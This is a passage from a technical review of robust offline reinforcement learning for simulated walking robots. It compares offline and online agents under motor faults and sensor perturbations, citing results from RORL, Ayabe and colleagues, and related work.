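With T = 10, the torque worth 120 gets about 55 times the weight of the torque worth 80. A smaller T makes the imitation more selective.

Kostrikov and colleagues use the uneven weighting only across actions. They keep the ordinary average over each action's outcomes, because otherwise a torque with a lucky outcome would look like a good one. IQL's value estimates therefore assume that the agent will choose one of the better recorded actions, but they average over how the environment responds. A worst-case objective would require estimates that assume an unfavorable response.

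### The argument from a weak motor

*Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) argues that conservative offline learning is incompatible with robustness to action perturbations. In the paper's description, conservative learning maximises Q(s, π(s)) while keeping the policy within a distance ε of the behaviour policy. Lemma 1 assumes that, in some states, a policy can perform well under a fault only if its intended actions are more than ε from the behaviour policy's. A method that enforces the limit then "cannot generally be expected" to learn these actions from the dataset alone.

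According to the proof sketch, undisturbed data contain no outcomes of disturbed actions, so the algorithm can't learn from them how to compensate. The requirement to stay close to the data also stops the policy from changing enough to do so.

Suppose the recorded command to a joint in some posture is 0.50, where 1 is full torque, and the motor now delivers only 70 percent of its command. The old command produces 0.35. To get 0.50, the policy would have to command 0.50/0.7, or about 0.71. If the method lets the policy move at most 0.10 from the recorded command, the highest command is 0.60, which delivers 0.42 and makes up less than half of the missing torque.

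Ayabe and colleagues expect the conflict to be stronger when an adversary chooses the fault. The adversary looks for disturbances that hurt the current policy, and compensating for them tends to require actions that are rare in the data. Even if the data contain the right command, a conservative method discourages the policy from relying on it because it is rare, as the distance of 19 in the CQL example illustrates.

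### How far the argument reaches

Lemma 1 does not rule out offline robustness, which Ayabe and colleagues say may still be achievable if the dataset already covers the compensating actions. The assumption of a fixed ε fits some methods better than others. The closest equivalent is Φ in BCQ, although BCQ measures it from the proposed torques, which can vary widely if the data do. In TD3+BC, with the same λ as before, the policy could reach a torque of 0.71 if the critic's value still rose by about 34 per unit of torque there.

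However, a critic trained on undisturbed data should not show such a rise. On a healthy motor, a command of 0.71 delivers a torque of 0.71, so if 0.50 was the right torque, the critic should assign 0.71 a lower value. Dropping the constraint would therefore bring back the extrapolation errors without teaching the policy to compensate. An online agent in an undisturbed simulator has the same problem, since it can try 0.71 but that torque will overshoot.

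The fault formula also suggests a way around the lemma, though this is an inference from the formula and not an experimental result. A command of 0.71 to the weak motor executes a torque of 0.50, and the data do contain the outcome of 0.50. Only the command is unfamiliar. A learner that knows the form and size of the fault could apply the limit to the executed torque:

|0.7 · π(s) − a| ≤ 0.10

With a = 0.50, this allows commands from 0.57 to 0.86, whereas the original limit allowed 0.40 to 0.60. In the simplest case, an engineer could train an ordinary offline policy and divide its command to the weak joint by 0.7. The lemma still holds for methods that measure distance by the command, but a method can use a different measure.

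This works only while the motor has torque to spare. Reproducing a recorded torque of 0.90 would take a command of 1.29, which is beyond full power. The robot would then need a different gait, and the data may be of little use for that.

It also requires knowing the exact fault. If the engineer knows only that the motor delivers between 70 and 130 percent of its command, a command c could produce any action from 0.7c to 1.3c.

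| Command | Torque at 70 percent | Torque at 100 percent | Torque at 130 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The command that fixes a weak motor badly overshoots on a strong one. To compare commands by their worst case, the learner needs

min over k from 0.7 to 1.3 of Q(s, k · c)

Suppose the recorded torques in this posture all lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The largest is about 1.2 times the smallest, but the largest torque that any single command can produce is almost 1.9 times the smallest. Every command can therefore produce torques outside the recorded range, and the critic must extrapolate to estimate their value.

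Conservative value estimates do not solve this. If training lowers the values of unseen torques, as CQL does, the minimum will tend to be at one of them, so most commands will get low values whether or not they would make the robot fall. Without this lowering, the minimum can miss a dangerous torque whose value the critic overestimates. The online method of Nie and colleagues takes a similar minimum, but it keeps collecting data that can correct the critic.

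A constant fault might be easier to handle, because the robot could measure it. A model trained on undisturbed data could estimate the executed torque from the change in posture, and dividing that estimate by the commanded torque would give the motor's strength. The controller could then treat the fault as known. This approach would fail against an adversary that changes the fault at every step, and it would require the robot to stay upright long enough to take the measurement.

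For this kind of fault, more varied data would help even if it all came from a healthy motor. Recorded outcomes for executed torques from 0.35 to 0.65 in the same posture would cover every torque that a command of 0.50 could produce. Random noise in the behaviour policy could supply some of this variety. The dataset also needs outcomes in the states that follow, because a robot that receives the wrong torque soon ends up in a different posture.

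### States that the data do not contain

The four methods mainly guard against unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues note that training never evaluates the critic at an unfamiliar state, because s' always comes from the dataset, but that the policy may reach such states when it runs. A Hopper that gets 0.42 when it needs 0.50 may sag into an unfamiliar state. Staying close to the data gives the policy little guidance there, because the dataset has no recorded action nearby.

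Even without a fault or disturbance, an offline policy with a good average return can have some very poor episodes. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared its worst episode with its average. Online TD3's worst episodes were typically close to its average, but the returns of all the offline algorithms they tested varied surprisingly widely. TD3+BC always chooses the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy cannot explain its variation. Fujimoto and Gu suspect the cause is poor generalisation to states missing from the data.

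Later work gives generalisation a larger role. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) considered three possible causes of poor offline performance: an inaccurate value function, a poor method of deriving a policy from it, and a policy that generalises badly to the states it encounters when it runs. To compare the first two, they used algorithms that learn the value function separately from the policy and varied the amount of data for each. They tested these in eight environments, including robot walking and manipulation tasks.

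The method used to extract the policy often mattered more than the method used to learn the values. An objective like TD3+BC's, which favors high-value actions while keeping the policy close to the data, did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On one HalfCheetah task, with values from IQL, it scored 101, compared with 71 for weighted imitation. On Hopper the two were almost equal, at 52 and 53. Weighted imitation can therefore leave useful information in the value function unused. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) presents both methods for use with IQL.

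On the third cause, Park and colleagues conclude that offline algorithms often already choose very good actions in states like those in the data, and that mistakes in unfamiliar states are the main limit on their performance. They recommend collecting data with broad coverage, even from worse policies, and using the value function to adjust the policy while it runs. This adjustment depends on the value function being more reliable than the policy in unfamiliar states.

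This finding concerns ordinary offline learning, but it weakens the case for treating the distance limit as the main obstacle to robustness. Even if a method allowed the command of 0.71 and the policy had learned it for the recorded posture, the policy would still have to choose well in the postures that a weak knee produces. It may already be unreliable in those postures when the knee is healthy.

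Too much conservatism can make generalisation worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Data Splitting*, argue that a sharp boundary around the data leads to unrealistic values for actions near that boundary. Their method divides the dataset into two parts, trains the model on one and tests it on the other. It repeatedly searches for the division on which the model generalises worst and trains the model to do better on it. They report significant improvements when they add the method to existing offline algorithms.

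This resembles adversarial training but needs no environment, because both parts of the divided dataset consist of real transitions with known outcomes. But the adversary can only rearrange what the dataset contains. It can make the model practise on unusual postures and torques from the recordings, but if the robot was healthy throughout, no division of the data will include a fall caused by a weak knee.

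## Tests of offline and online agents under perturbed actions

If the argument about conservative learning is right, weak motors should cause offline agents more trouble than any other disturbance. Ayabe and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2024 paper. They gave simulated robots a constant motor fault and compared offline agents, which had learned from recordings, with agents that had learned online. When the recordings came from an expert, the offline agents did far worse than the online agents on two of the three robots. Most of that gap closed when the recordings came from a less skilled controller.

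### The robots and the fault

The Hopper has three motors, HalfCheetah has six and the Ant has eight. For each robot, Ayabe and colleagues trained offline agents with BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on the expert recordings in D4RL. They also trained online agents with PPO, SAC and TD3, which learned by acting in the simulator.

The factor that multiplies each motor's torque, constant within an episode, lies between 0.7 and 1.3 on the Hopper and HalfCheetah, and between 0.5 and 1.5 on the Ant. In the random condition, the simulator draws each factor uniformly from this range. In the adversarial condition, a search method called differential evolution looks for the combination of factors that hurts the agent most:

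1. The search starts with a population of random faults (45 for the Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah, 120 for the Ant) and measures the agent's average return under each.
2. To build a new candidate, it takes the most damaging fault so far and adds the difference between two other faults, scaled by a random number between 0.5 and 1. It then swaps some of the candidate's factors for those of an existing fault and cuts off any that exceed the limits.
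3. If the agent does no better under the candidate than under the existing fault, the candidate takes its place.
4. The search repeats this for 30 generations.

This method requires many simulator runs, but it treats the policy as a black box and does not require training an adversary alongside it. Ayabe and colleagues then averaged each agent's return over 1,000 episodes per condition.

### Results with expert recordings

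Each figure in the table is the average of three algorithms.

| Robot | Agents | No fault | Random fault | Adversarial fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
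| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

The contrast was clearest on HalfCheetah. With unperturbed actions, the offline agents earned about 50 percent more than the online agents, but under attack they kept 6 percent of their return, while the online agents kept 58 percent. On the Ant, all three offline agents had negative returns under attack, while all three online agents still had positive returns.

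The Hopper result is much weaker evidence. A Hopper earns 1 point per step for staying up, so one that stood still for a whole episode would score about 1,000. All six agents scored below 500 under attack, which suggests that they all fell early. The offline and online scores also overlap, with offline TD3+BC at 424 and online PPO at 346.

Averages over different algorithms can mislead, so it helps to compare TD3 with the closely related TD3+BC. Under attack, online TD3 scored 487, 3,713 and 685 on the three robots, and offline TD3+BC scored 424, 1,227 and −1,209. The online agent scored higher on every robot, consistent with the averages. Both algorithms produce deterministic policies, so randomness in the online agents' actions during the test cannot explain the gap.

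The gap between offline and online agents was much smaller under random faults than under adversarial ones. The offline agents kept between 64 and 72 percent of their undisturbed return, and the online agents between 67 and 83 percent. On HalfCheetah, the offline agents still earned a higher absolute return. Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are significantly more vulnerable to both kinds of fault, but only the adversarial results on HalfCheetah and the Ant support a claim that strong.

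### Recordings from a less skilled controller

D4RL also contains "medium" recordings, made by a less well-trained policy, and "medium-expert" recordings, which combine the medium and expert sets. Ayabe and colleagues trained the same three offline algorithms on each set. The table gives the average return under attack, with the undisturbed return in brackets.

| Robot | Expert data | Medium-expert data | Medium data | Online |
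|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 376 (2,533) | 462 (2,289) | 649 (1,733) | 426 (3,039) |
| HalfCheetah | 595 (10,814) | 1,817 (9,756) | 3,281 (5,536) | 4,180 (7,187) |
| Ant | −1,280 (4,467) | 1,459 (4,323) | 1,711 (3,980) | 1,427 (5,641) |

The paper reports an average of 700 for the Hopper's medium-expert agents under attack, but the three individual scores, 453, 500 and 432, average 462. It also reports an average of 1,262 for the same agents under random faults, which should be 1,359. The other averages match the scores in their rows.

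With medium data, the offline agents beat the online average on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah they scored below that average, but their return of 3,281 was higher than online SAC's 2,841, and they kept 59 percent of their undisturbed return, almost the same share as the online agents. An agent trained on a fixed dataset with no disturbed runs can therefore withstand this attack about as well as an ordinary online agent.

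Training on medium data made the agents more robust to attack but lowered their undisturbed return. On HalfCheetah, it halved that return, and under random faults the medium-data agents earned 5,103, compared with 7,756 for the expert-data agents. An engineer who expects ordinary wear, not the worst possible combination of faults, might still prefer the expert recordings for that robot. On the Ant, medium data lowered the undisturbed return by only 11 percent and raised the return under attack by almost 3,000 points.

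Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to coverage. They grouped similar state-action pairs from the expert and medium datasets into 100 clusters and counted how many fell into each. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the medium data was spread more evenly over the clusters, while the expert data was concentrated in a few. On Hopper, the two datasets had nearly the same spread and the gains were smaller, which fits the explanation. The explanation also fits Park and colleagues' advice to collect broad data, even from worse policies.

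Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. The Hopper's return under attack rose by 73 percent with medium data, even though coverage had hardly changed. The medium-expert dataset contains every transition in the medium dataset plus the expert transitions, so if only coverage mattered, it should produce agents at least as robust as the medium data alone. On average, it produced less robust agents on all three robots.

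A second possible cause is the gait itself. A conservative agent trained on medium data moves roughly as the medium controller did, and a slower gait may tolerate a wrong torque better than one tuned for speed. Adding expert data would then pull the agent back towards the faster, more fragile gait. The experiment changed the gait and the coverage together, so it cannot separate their effects. A dataset that recorded the expert's gait with more varied torques around it would help.

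### Training on altered recordings

Online agents become more robust by training under disturbance, so Ayabe and colleagues tried an offline equivalent. They multiplied the recorded actions in the expert dataset by random or adversarial fault factors, left the rewards and next states unchanged, and trained the offline agents on the result. For this test they limited the Ant's factors to between 0.7 and 1.3 as well, because training with the wider range had not worked well enough. The table again gives the return under attack, with the undisturbed return in brackets.

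| Robot | Original actions | Randomly scaled actions | Adversarially scaled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 376 (2,533) | 444 (2,525) | 333 (454) |
| HalfCheetah | 595 (10,814) | 437 (8,687) | 21 (857) |
| Ant | 1,689 (4,467) | 2,036 (4,438) | 233 (1,069) |

Random scaling made little difference to robustness, but adversarial scaling made the agents perform very poorly even on healthy robots. Ayabe and colleagues explain that the altered datasets contain the perturbed actions without their outcomes, so the agent cannot evaluate those actions or learn to correct them.

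Besides missing some outcomes, the altered data contain wrong ones. Suppose the expert commanded a torque of 0.50 and the Hopper pushed off cleanly. If the fault factor is 0.7, the altered dataset pairs a command of 0.35 with the same push-off. An agent that learns from this record will command 0.35 where the robot needs 0.50, and a weak motor will deliver only about 0.25. The agent would have to command 0.71 to compensate for the fault, so it has learned to change its command in the wrong direction. If the motor is too strong, the agent learns to command more torque when it should command less.

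This explanation is inferred from the procedure, but it can be tested against the published scores. If it is right, an agent that has learned the scaled commands should behave on a healthy robot much as the original agent behaves on a faulty one. The two returns are 454 and 376 on the Hopper, and 857 and 595 on HalfCheetah, which is close given how far both lie below the original undisturbed returns. The Ant fits less well, at 1,069 and 1,689. Random faults should also sometimes cancel the learned error, and on all three robots the agents trained on adversarially scaled actions did better with random faults than with no fault (523 against 454 on the Hopper, 1,805 against 857 on HalfCheetah, and 1,459 against 1,069 on the Ant).

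Random scaling is less harmful because the errors average out. Across many similar postures, a torque of 0.50 becomes anything from 0.35 to 0.65, but the average stays near 0.50, so an agent that imitates the average learns roughly the original command. The Hopper's TD3+BC agent scored 3,597 before random scaling and 3,594 after it. Averaging does not explain the result for IQL, whose undisturbed HalfCheetah return fell from 9,316 to 3,618.

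The test is therefore weak evidence about whether training on data from real disturbances would help, because recordings from a Hopper with a weak knee would pair each command with its true outcome. For a known fault, dividing the recorded torques by 0.7 instead of multiplying them by 0.7 would also give nearly accurate records, apart from the small effort term in the reward.

### How much of the gap comes from learning offline

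None of the online agents had adversarial training, so it does not explain their advantage on HalfCheetah and the Ant, and the experiment does not measure how far it would widen the gap. Part of the advantage may come from exploration. An online agent tries random actions while it learns, so its training data include the effects of torques that differ from the one its current policy would select, as well as the awkward postures that follow. An expert recording may contain few such torques or postures.

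The undisturbed returns show that the two groups also learned different gaits. On HalfCheetah, the offline agents imitated a controller that ran much faster than any of the online agents, so the attack may have exposed the fragility of that gait rather than a weakness of offline learning. Ayabe and colleagues attacked only the agents they had trained, but attacking the controller that made the recordings would test this directly. If its return also fell to about 600 under its own worst fault, the offline agents inherited most of their fragility. If it kept several thousand points, the loss came from learning offline.

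A later experiment gives some evidence that gait does not fully explain the fragility. In their 2025 paper, Ayabe and colleagues let TD3+BC agents continue learning online with healthy motors. HalfCheetah's score under attack rose from 12 to 41 on the D4RL scale, where 100 matches an expert, while its undisturbed score slipped from 97 to 93, so the agent stayed nearly as fast. However, the extra training also dropped the behaviour-cloning term, so the gain could come from new data, the freedom to depart from the recorded actions, or both.

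The strength of the attack also matters. Ayabe and colleagues chose the fault limits by testing offline agents at several strengths and picking values at which those trained on expert data clearly failed. On the Ant, these agents scored 1,689 with a limit of 0.3 but below zero with the chosen limit of 0.5. The paper did not use online agents to choose this limit, and it compares the two groups on the Ant only at 0.5. Because the limit was chosen to make offline agents fail, the comparison may exaggerate the online agents' advantage.

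It is also uncertain how often the result would recur with newly trained agents. The standard deviations in the 2024 paper measure variation between test episodes, and the paper does not report how many times each algorithm was trained from scratch.

All the tests took place in a simulator, with one kind of fault, a constant scaling of torque. Ayabe and colleagues argue that the weakness belongs to offline learning rather than to the simulator, because no offline agent can observe how a real motor distorts its commands, for example by responding late. That is a reasonable expectation, but the tests did not include delays, and in their 2025 paper Ayabe and colleagues list action delays among the problems that their method cannot handle without reformulation.

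### Changed bodies and new environments

No independent group appears to have repeated this comparison with the same robots and faults. The 2025 paper by Ayabe and colleagues reuses the offline scores from the 2024 paper, so the agreement between the two is not a replication.

The broadest recent test is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested 17 robust algorithms, some online and some offline, under 273 settings of disturbed observations, actions, dynamics and other conditions. The robust algorithms did better on average than standard ones, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. Robust online methods gained more over their standard counterparts than robust offline methods did. This is consistent with robustness being harder to add offline, but because the baselines differ, it does not show which kind of agent has the higher worst-case return.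 The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the robot's body instead of its motors. They trained a Hopper policy on the D4RL expert data and a million steps from a second Hopper whose joints rotated through a smaller range. When they altered the joints at test time, the return fell by 40.9 percent under the medium change and 72.4 percent under the hard one. The losses were larger at every level when they trained with only a tenth of the original robot's data. They suggest that the policy overfits to the dynamics in a small dataset.

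In that experiment, data from a changed body did not prevent the collapse. But the training method filters the second robot's data to learn a good policy for the first, so it was not meant to prepare the policy for changed joints. The experiment also had no online agent for comparison.

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) did include an online comparison. It used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. PPO agents learned online on 200 levels of each game and then recorded a million transitions to train the offline agents. The offline data thus came from the same kind of agent as the online comparison, a control missing from the robot tests. On 100 unseen levels, every offline method did worse than PPO.

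The offline methods also scored lower than PPO on the 200 training levels, so poor generalisation does not explain all of their shortfall on new levels. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level, the offline methods matched PPO in most games. Plain imitation did better than BCQ, CQL and IQL on the new levels, even when half the data came from an agent with half the expert's performance.

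Increasing the data from 1 million to 10 million transitions on the same 200 levels raised the scores only slightly and left the gap between training and test levels almost unchanged. Spreading 1 million transitions over more levels, up to 100,000, significantly improved performance on new levels. For robots, this suggests that longer recordings of a single gait from an undamaged robot would do little for robustness, although new game levels, unlike adversarial faults, are not chosen to make the agent fail.

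Mediratta and colleagues believe that offline methods generalise worse than imitation learning because they avoid unfamiliar actions, and that PPO does better because it visits a wider range of states. They did not test the first belief directly, and later work complicates it. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies a two-jointed arm that must reach the centre of a circle. During training, the arm's shoulder sits at one of four evenly spaced points on the circle, and at test time it can sit anywhere on the circle.

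Rotating the whole scene does not change which torques are best, so a good policy should act the same way at every angle. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that an idealised network trained on given value estimates can still produce an optimal policy at new angles, however far those estimates lie below the true values. The estimates must be equally low at each of the four training positions, and the best action's estimate must stay clearly above the others. They also prove that in some problems, mildly pessimistic estimates that break this symmetry lead to worse policies than extremely pessimistic ones that preserve it. An uneven dataset can break the symmetry, because conservative methods lower their estimates most where data are scarce.

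The proposed remedy also alters the data, but it rotates the recorded transitions in a way that keeps them physically valid. If the arm and its shoulder turn together, the same joint torques produce the same motion, turned by the same angle. In tests with IQL and CQL, training the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of a state improved generalisation more than just adding the copies to the dataset.

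## Training against perturbed observations with a fixed dataset

A sensor error changes the policy's input but not the robot's physical state, so an algorithm can add sensor errors to recorded data without invalidating the recorded outcomes. Suppose a Hopper in posture s applied torque a and moved to posture s'. The algorithm shifts the numbers in s slightly to get a false reading ŝ, and trains the policy to choose the same torque for ŝ as for s. The recorded reward and next posture are still correct for that torque, because the body was actually in posture s. This method doesn't work for a weak motor, which delivers a different torque and so produces a different outcome from the one recorded.

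This makes observation errors the easiest disturbance to prepare for offline, as long as the right torque is nearly the same for both postures. The online smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues relies on the same condition, and an offline learner can compute that penalty from its recorded states. The offline learner is at a disadvantage because it can't use new experience to correct its critic.

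### Smoothing with pessimism

In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) first attacked policies that CQL had learned from medium-quality data for the two-legged Walker2d. They altered the observations to change the policy's action as much as possible. Even tiny alterations lowered the return considerably, and the critic's values differed sharply between similar postures. Adding a smoothing penalty to CQL made the policies much more robust.

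Robust offline reinforcement learning (RORL) builds on SAC and trains ten critics. The critics' ordinary target uses the lowest of the ten estimates for the next action. RORL adds three loss terms, all computed from false readings near the recorded states. For each recorded state s, it draws 10 or 20 random false readings ŝ, each with every normalised value within ε of the true one.

The policy term penalises changes in the policy's choice:

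β_P · max over ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

D is the Jeffreys divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. The algorithm approximates the maximum by sampling readings and using the worst one.

A second term smooths each critic. With δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a) for the recorded action a, the penalty is the largest value over ŝ of

(1 − τ)δ² if δ is positive, and τδ² if δ is negative

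At τ = 0.2, valuing ŝ 20 points above s gives a loss of 0.8 × 400 = 320, while valuing it 20 points below gives a loss of 0.2 × 400 = 80. Yang and colleagues treat underestimation as the lesser problem in offline learning.

Smoothing the critic is riskier than smoothing the policy. The policy term treats ŝ as a wrong reading of s, while the critic term treats it as a real posture with nearly the same value as s. Suppose s is a lean from which the Hopper can barely recover, with a value of 200, and ŝ is a slightly deeper lean from which it falls, with a value of 40. If the data contain s but not ŝ, smoothing pulls the estimate for ŝ towards 200, with no recorded falls from ŝ to correct it. The uneven weights do not prevent this, because they depend on how the estimate for ŝ compares with the estimate for s, not with the true value of ŝ. Smoothing alone can therefore give high values to postures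 outside the data that the robot should avoid.

RORL's third term counteracts this by lowering values where the critics disagree. The current policy picks an action â for the reading ŝ, and the algorithm computes u(ŝ, â), the standard deviation of the ten estimates. It then trains each critic towards

Q(ŝ, â) − λ · u(ŝ, â)

With λ = 1 and a standard deviation of 30, each critic's target is 30 below its present estimate. If the critics nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 2, the target is only 2 below. The algorithm recomputes the target at every update, so it keeps pushing the estimates down for as long as the critics disagree.

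Each critic minimises its squared error on the ordinary target, plus β_Q times the smoothing penalty and β_ood times the squared error on the lowered target. The policy minimises

−(lowest of the ten Q(s, a)) + α log π(a|s) + the policy term

where α rewards randomness, as in SAC. In all their experiments on the walking robots, Yang and colleagues set β_Q to just 0.0001. They left out the lowering term on HalfCheetah, where the lowest of ten critics was already pessimistic enough.

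Disagreement among the ten critics is an imperfect warning, because critics that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear problem, the bound on how much worse RORL's policy can be than the best policy is tighter than the bound for an earlier ensemble method. But the bound concerns performance without disturbance, and the proof assumes that neighbouring states have nearly equal values. That assumption fails where a small change in state determines whether the agent falls.

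### RORL's results

Without disturbances, RORL averaged 85.7 on 15 D4RL datasets. EDAC, the best earlier method, averaged 82.9 but needed up to 50 critics on some tasks; with ten, it averaged 71.2. Smoothing therefore did not have to reduce performance in normal conditions. However, these RORL agents trained with very small errors (ε no larger than 0.01). Yang and colleagues trained other agents with errors of up to 0.07 for the attack tests, so the 85.7 average does not apply to the policies that withstood the attacks.

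They tested those policies with random noise and with two kinds of attack. One searches for the reading that changes the action most, and the other for the reading that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. The simple version of each attack uses the worst of 50 random readings, and the stronger version refines 20 starting readings with ten gradient steps each. The scores below are for agents trained on medium data, averaged over error limits from 0 to 0.3 and given on the D4RL scale. The strongest attack is the gradient version of the Q-value attack.

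| Robot | RORL, random noise | EDAC, random noise | RORL, strongest attack | EDAC, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 58.6 | 59.2 | 28.2 | 25.0 |
| Walker2d | 94.1 | 95.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |
| Hopper | 84.8 | 72.2 | 34.7 | 23.7 |

EDAC scored slightly higher than RORL on two of the three robots under random noise. Under the strongest attack, RORL scored higher on all three, though by only 3 points on HalfCheetah. Even so, RORL's score on each robot was less than half its score under random noise.

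On Walker2d, Yang and colleagues also removed RORL's terms one at a time. The average over all five tests fell from 71.2 to 68.7 without critic smoothing, to 65.3 without policy smoothing, and to 45.2 without the lowering term. With the lowering term applied only at recorded states, the average was 52.4.

Pessimism about nearby states therefore contributed far more than smoothness, but not all of its contribution was resistance to attack. Removing the lowering term also reduced the score by 26 points under random noise, which hardly affects the complete method, so the agent probably walked worse even without perturbations. Removing policy smoothing reduced the score by just 1 point under random noise and by 12 under the simple attack on the action, as one would expect of a real defence.

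As argued earlier, conservatism keeps the policy from the actions it needs when motors are weak. It conflicts much less with robustness to perturbed observations. A robot with a faulty sensor and working motors still needs roughly the torque that worked in its true posture, so staying close to the data can help it.

Smoothing without corresponding pessimism gave mixed results. It helped CQL, which already lowers the values of unseen actions. It slightly helped IQL on Walker2d and Hopper but had little effect on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, it slightly improved EDAC for errors between 0.2 and 0.3 but made it clearly worse overall.

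### Attacking the actor and the critic during training

RORL needs an ensemble of critics. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, asked whether a similar defence works for common offline algorithms without one. At each training step, their framework takes recorded states, computes a damaging false reading s̃ for each, and adds a penalty to the usual objective. The critic defence penalises

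(Q(s̃, a) − Q(s, a))²

and the actor defence, which acts on the policy, penalises

(π(s̃) − π(s))²

Neither defence lowers the value of unfamiliar states, so the method relies on the conservatism of the algorithm underneath.

The framework can compute s̃ in several ways. A critic attack searches for the reading that minimises Q(s, π(s̃)), the estimated value in the true state s of the action the policy chooses from s̃. An actor attack searches for the reading that changes the action most, without using value estimates. Both use five gradient steps and an error limit of 0.05. The simplest attack is random noise.

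In the "robust critic attack", the attacker first runs the finished policy in the test environment for up to 10,000 transitions and trains a separate critic on them. Nguyen and colleagues added this attack because they do not trust the critic that offline training produces. The attack requires new data, so an evaluator with a simulator can use it but a purely offline learner cannot.

The experiments tested TD3+BC on three robots, each with expert, medium-expert and medium-replay data. Medium-replay data are collected while training a policy until it is half-skilled. On a scale where 1 matches an expert, the undefended agents scored 0.87 without an attack, 0.71 under random noise, 0.53 under the actor attack, 0.37 under the critic attack and 0.32 under the robust critic attack. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of outliers.

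The actor defence raised the average score across the attacks from 0.53 to 0.57, and the critic defence raised it to 0.55. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as gains of 11 and 10 percent, but the gains calculated from the published scores are about 8 and 4 percent. The actor defence recovered roughly an eighth of the gap between the undefended score under attack and the undisturbed score.

Averaging over attacks also overstates performance on a worst-case objective. The next table gives each agent's lowest score across the four attacks, taken from the detailed results and on the usual D4RL scale.

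| Data and robot | No defence | Critic defence | Actor defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, Hopper | 79 | 98 | 87 |
| Expert, HalfCheetah | 26 | 27 | 24 |
| Expert, Walker2d | 67 | 48 | 77 |
| Medium-expert, Hopper | 25 | 45 | 38 |
| Medium-expert, HalfCheetah | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| Medium-expert, Walker2d | 44 | 60 | 55 |
| Medium-replay, Hopper | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| Medium-replay, HalfCheetah | 22 | 29 | 21 |
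| Medium-replay, Walker2d | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Either defence raised the average from 35 to 39, but the actor defence lowered the worst score in five of the nine cases and the critic defence lowered it in four. Both helped clearly with medium-expert data on Hopper and Walker2d. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the critic defence suits broad, high-reward data and may not work with narrow expert data or poor data. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between the five training runs. Nguyen and colleagues also tried five penalty strengths and reported the best results. This favours the defended agents, and someone without a simulator could not choose the strength in the same way.

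The paper describes the improvement as consistent in both clean and attacked environments, but its detailed results show that, with medium-expert data, the actor defence lowered HalfCheetah's clean score from 92 to 67.

### When the attack is weak

An attack that uses the agent's own critic to choose perturbations is only as good as that critic. If the critic overrates a dangerous torque, the attack misses the readings that would trigger it. The policy is then not trained against those readings, and the same error in testing makes it look more robust than it is.

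Nguyen and colleagues found a clear case of this with CQL on Walker2d. Its score fell from 56 to 37 under an attack that used CQL's own critic, and to 14 under one that used the critic trained on new data. For TD3+BC, the attack using its own critic was stronger, with a score of 44 compared with 48 under the new critic. BCQ scored about the same under both. An evaluator therefore has to try several attacks and keep the lowest score.

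Yang and colleagues found that the critic used in an attack could distort a comparison between methods. On Walker2d, under the largest errors in the simple version of the value attack, RORL beat EDAC by 37 points when the attacker used each agent's own critic and by 51 points when it used the same critic against both. Attacks guided by EDAC's uneven critic were apparently less effective than those guided by RORL's smoother one, so the usual test, which uses each agent's own critic, understated RORL's advantage.

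The actor attack does not use the critic, but it also does not distinguish harmful changes of action from harmless ones. Neither research group tested its policies against an adversary trained by interacting with the finished policy. In the 2021 online tests, such an adversary reduced an ordinary PPO Hopper policy's return to less than half of what it was under a critic-based attack. The offline scores are probably too high because they were measured without this kind of adversary.

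### When the robot leaves the recorded states

Perturbing a recorded state during training covers only a single decision. When the robot runs, a false reading may still change the torque slightly, which moves the robot into a posture that the dataset may not contain. If it doesn't, the next false reading shifts an unfamiliar posture, for which training never compared the policy's choices.

With ε = 0.05, for example, the algorithm smooths the policy only within 0.05 of each recorded state. If slightly wrong torques each move a normalised joint angle by 0.02 in the same direction, and the policy does not correct the drift, the true angle is 0.06 from the recorded one after three steps of an episode that can last 1,000. RORL's lowered values make the policy less likely to move towards such postures, but they do not train it to recover from them.

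This also weakens the theoretical support for smoothing. The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved depends on the largest change in the policy over all states, and an offline algorithm can measure the change only around the recorded states. An online algorithm does not check every state either, but over time it also checks the postures that its own mistakes leave the robot in.

### When the right action changes abruptly

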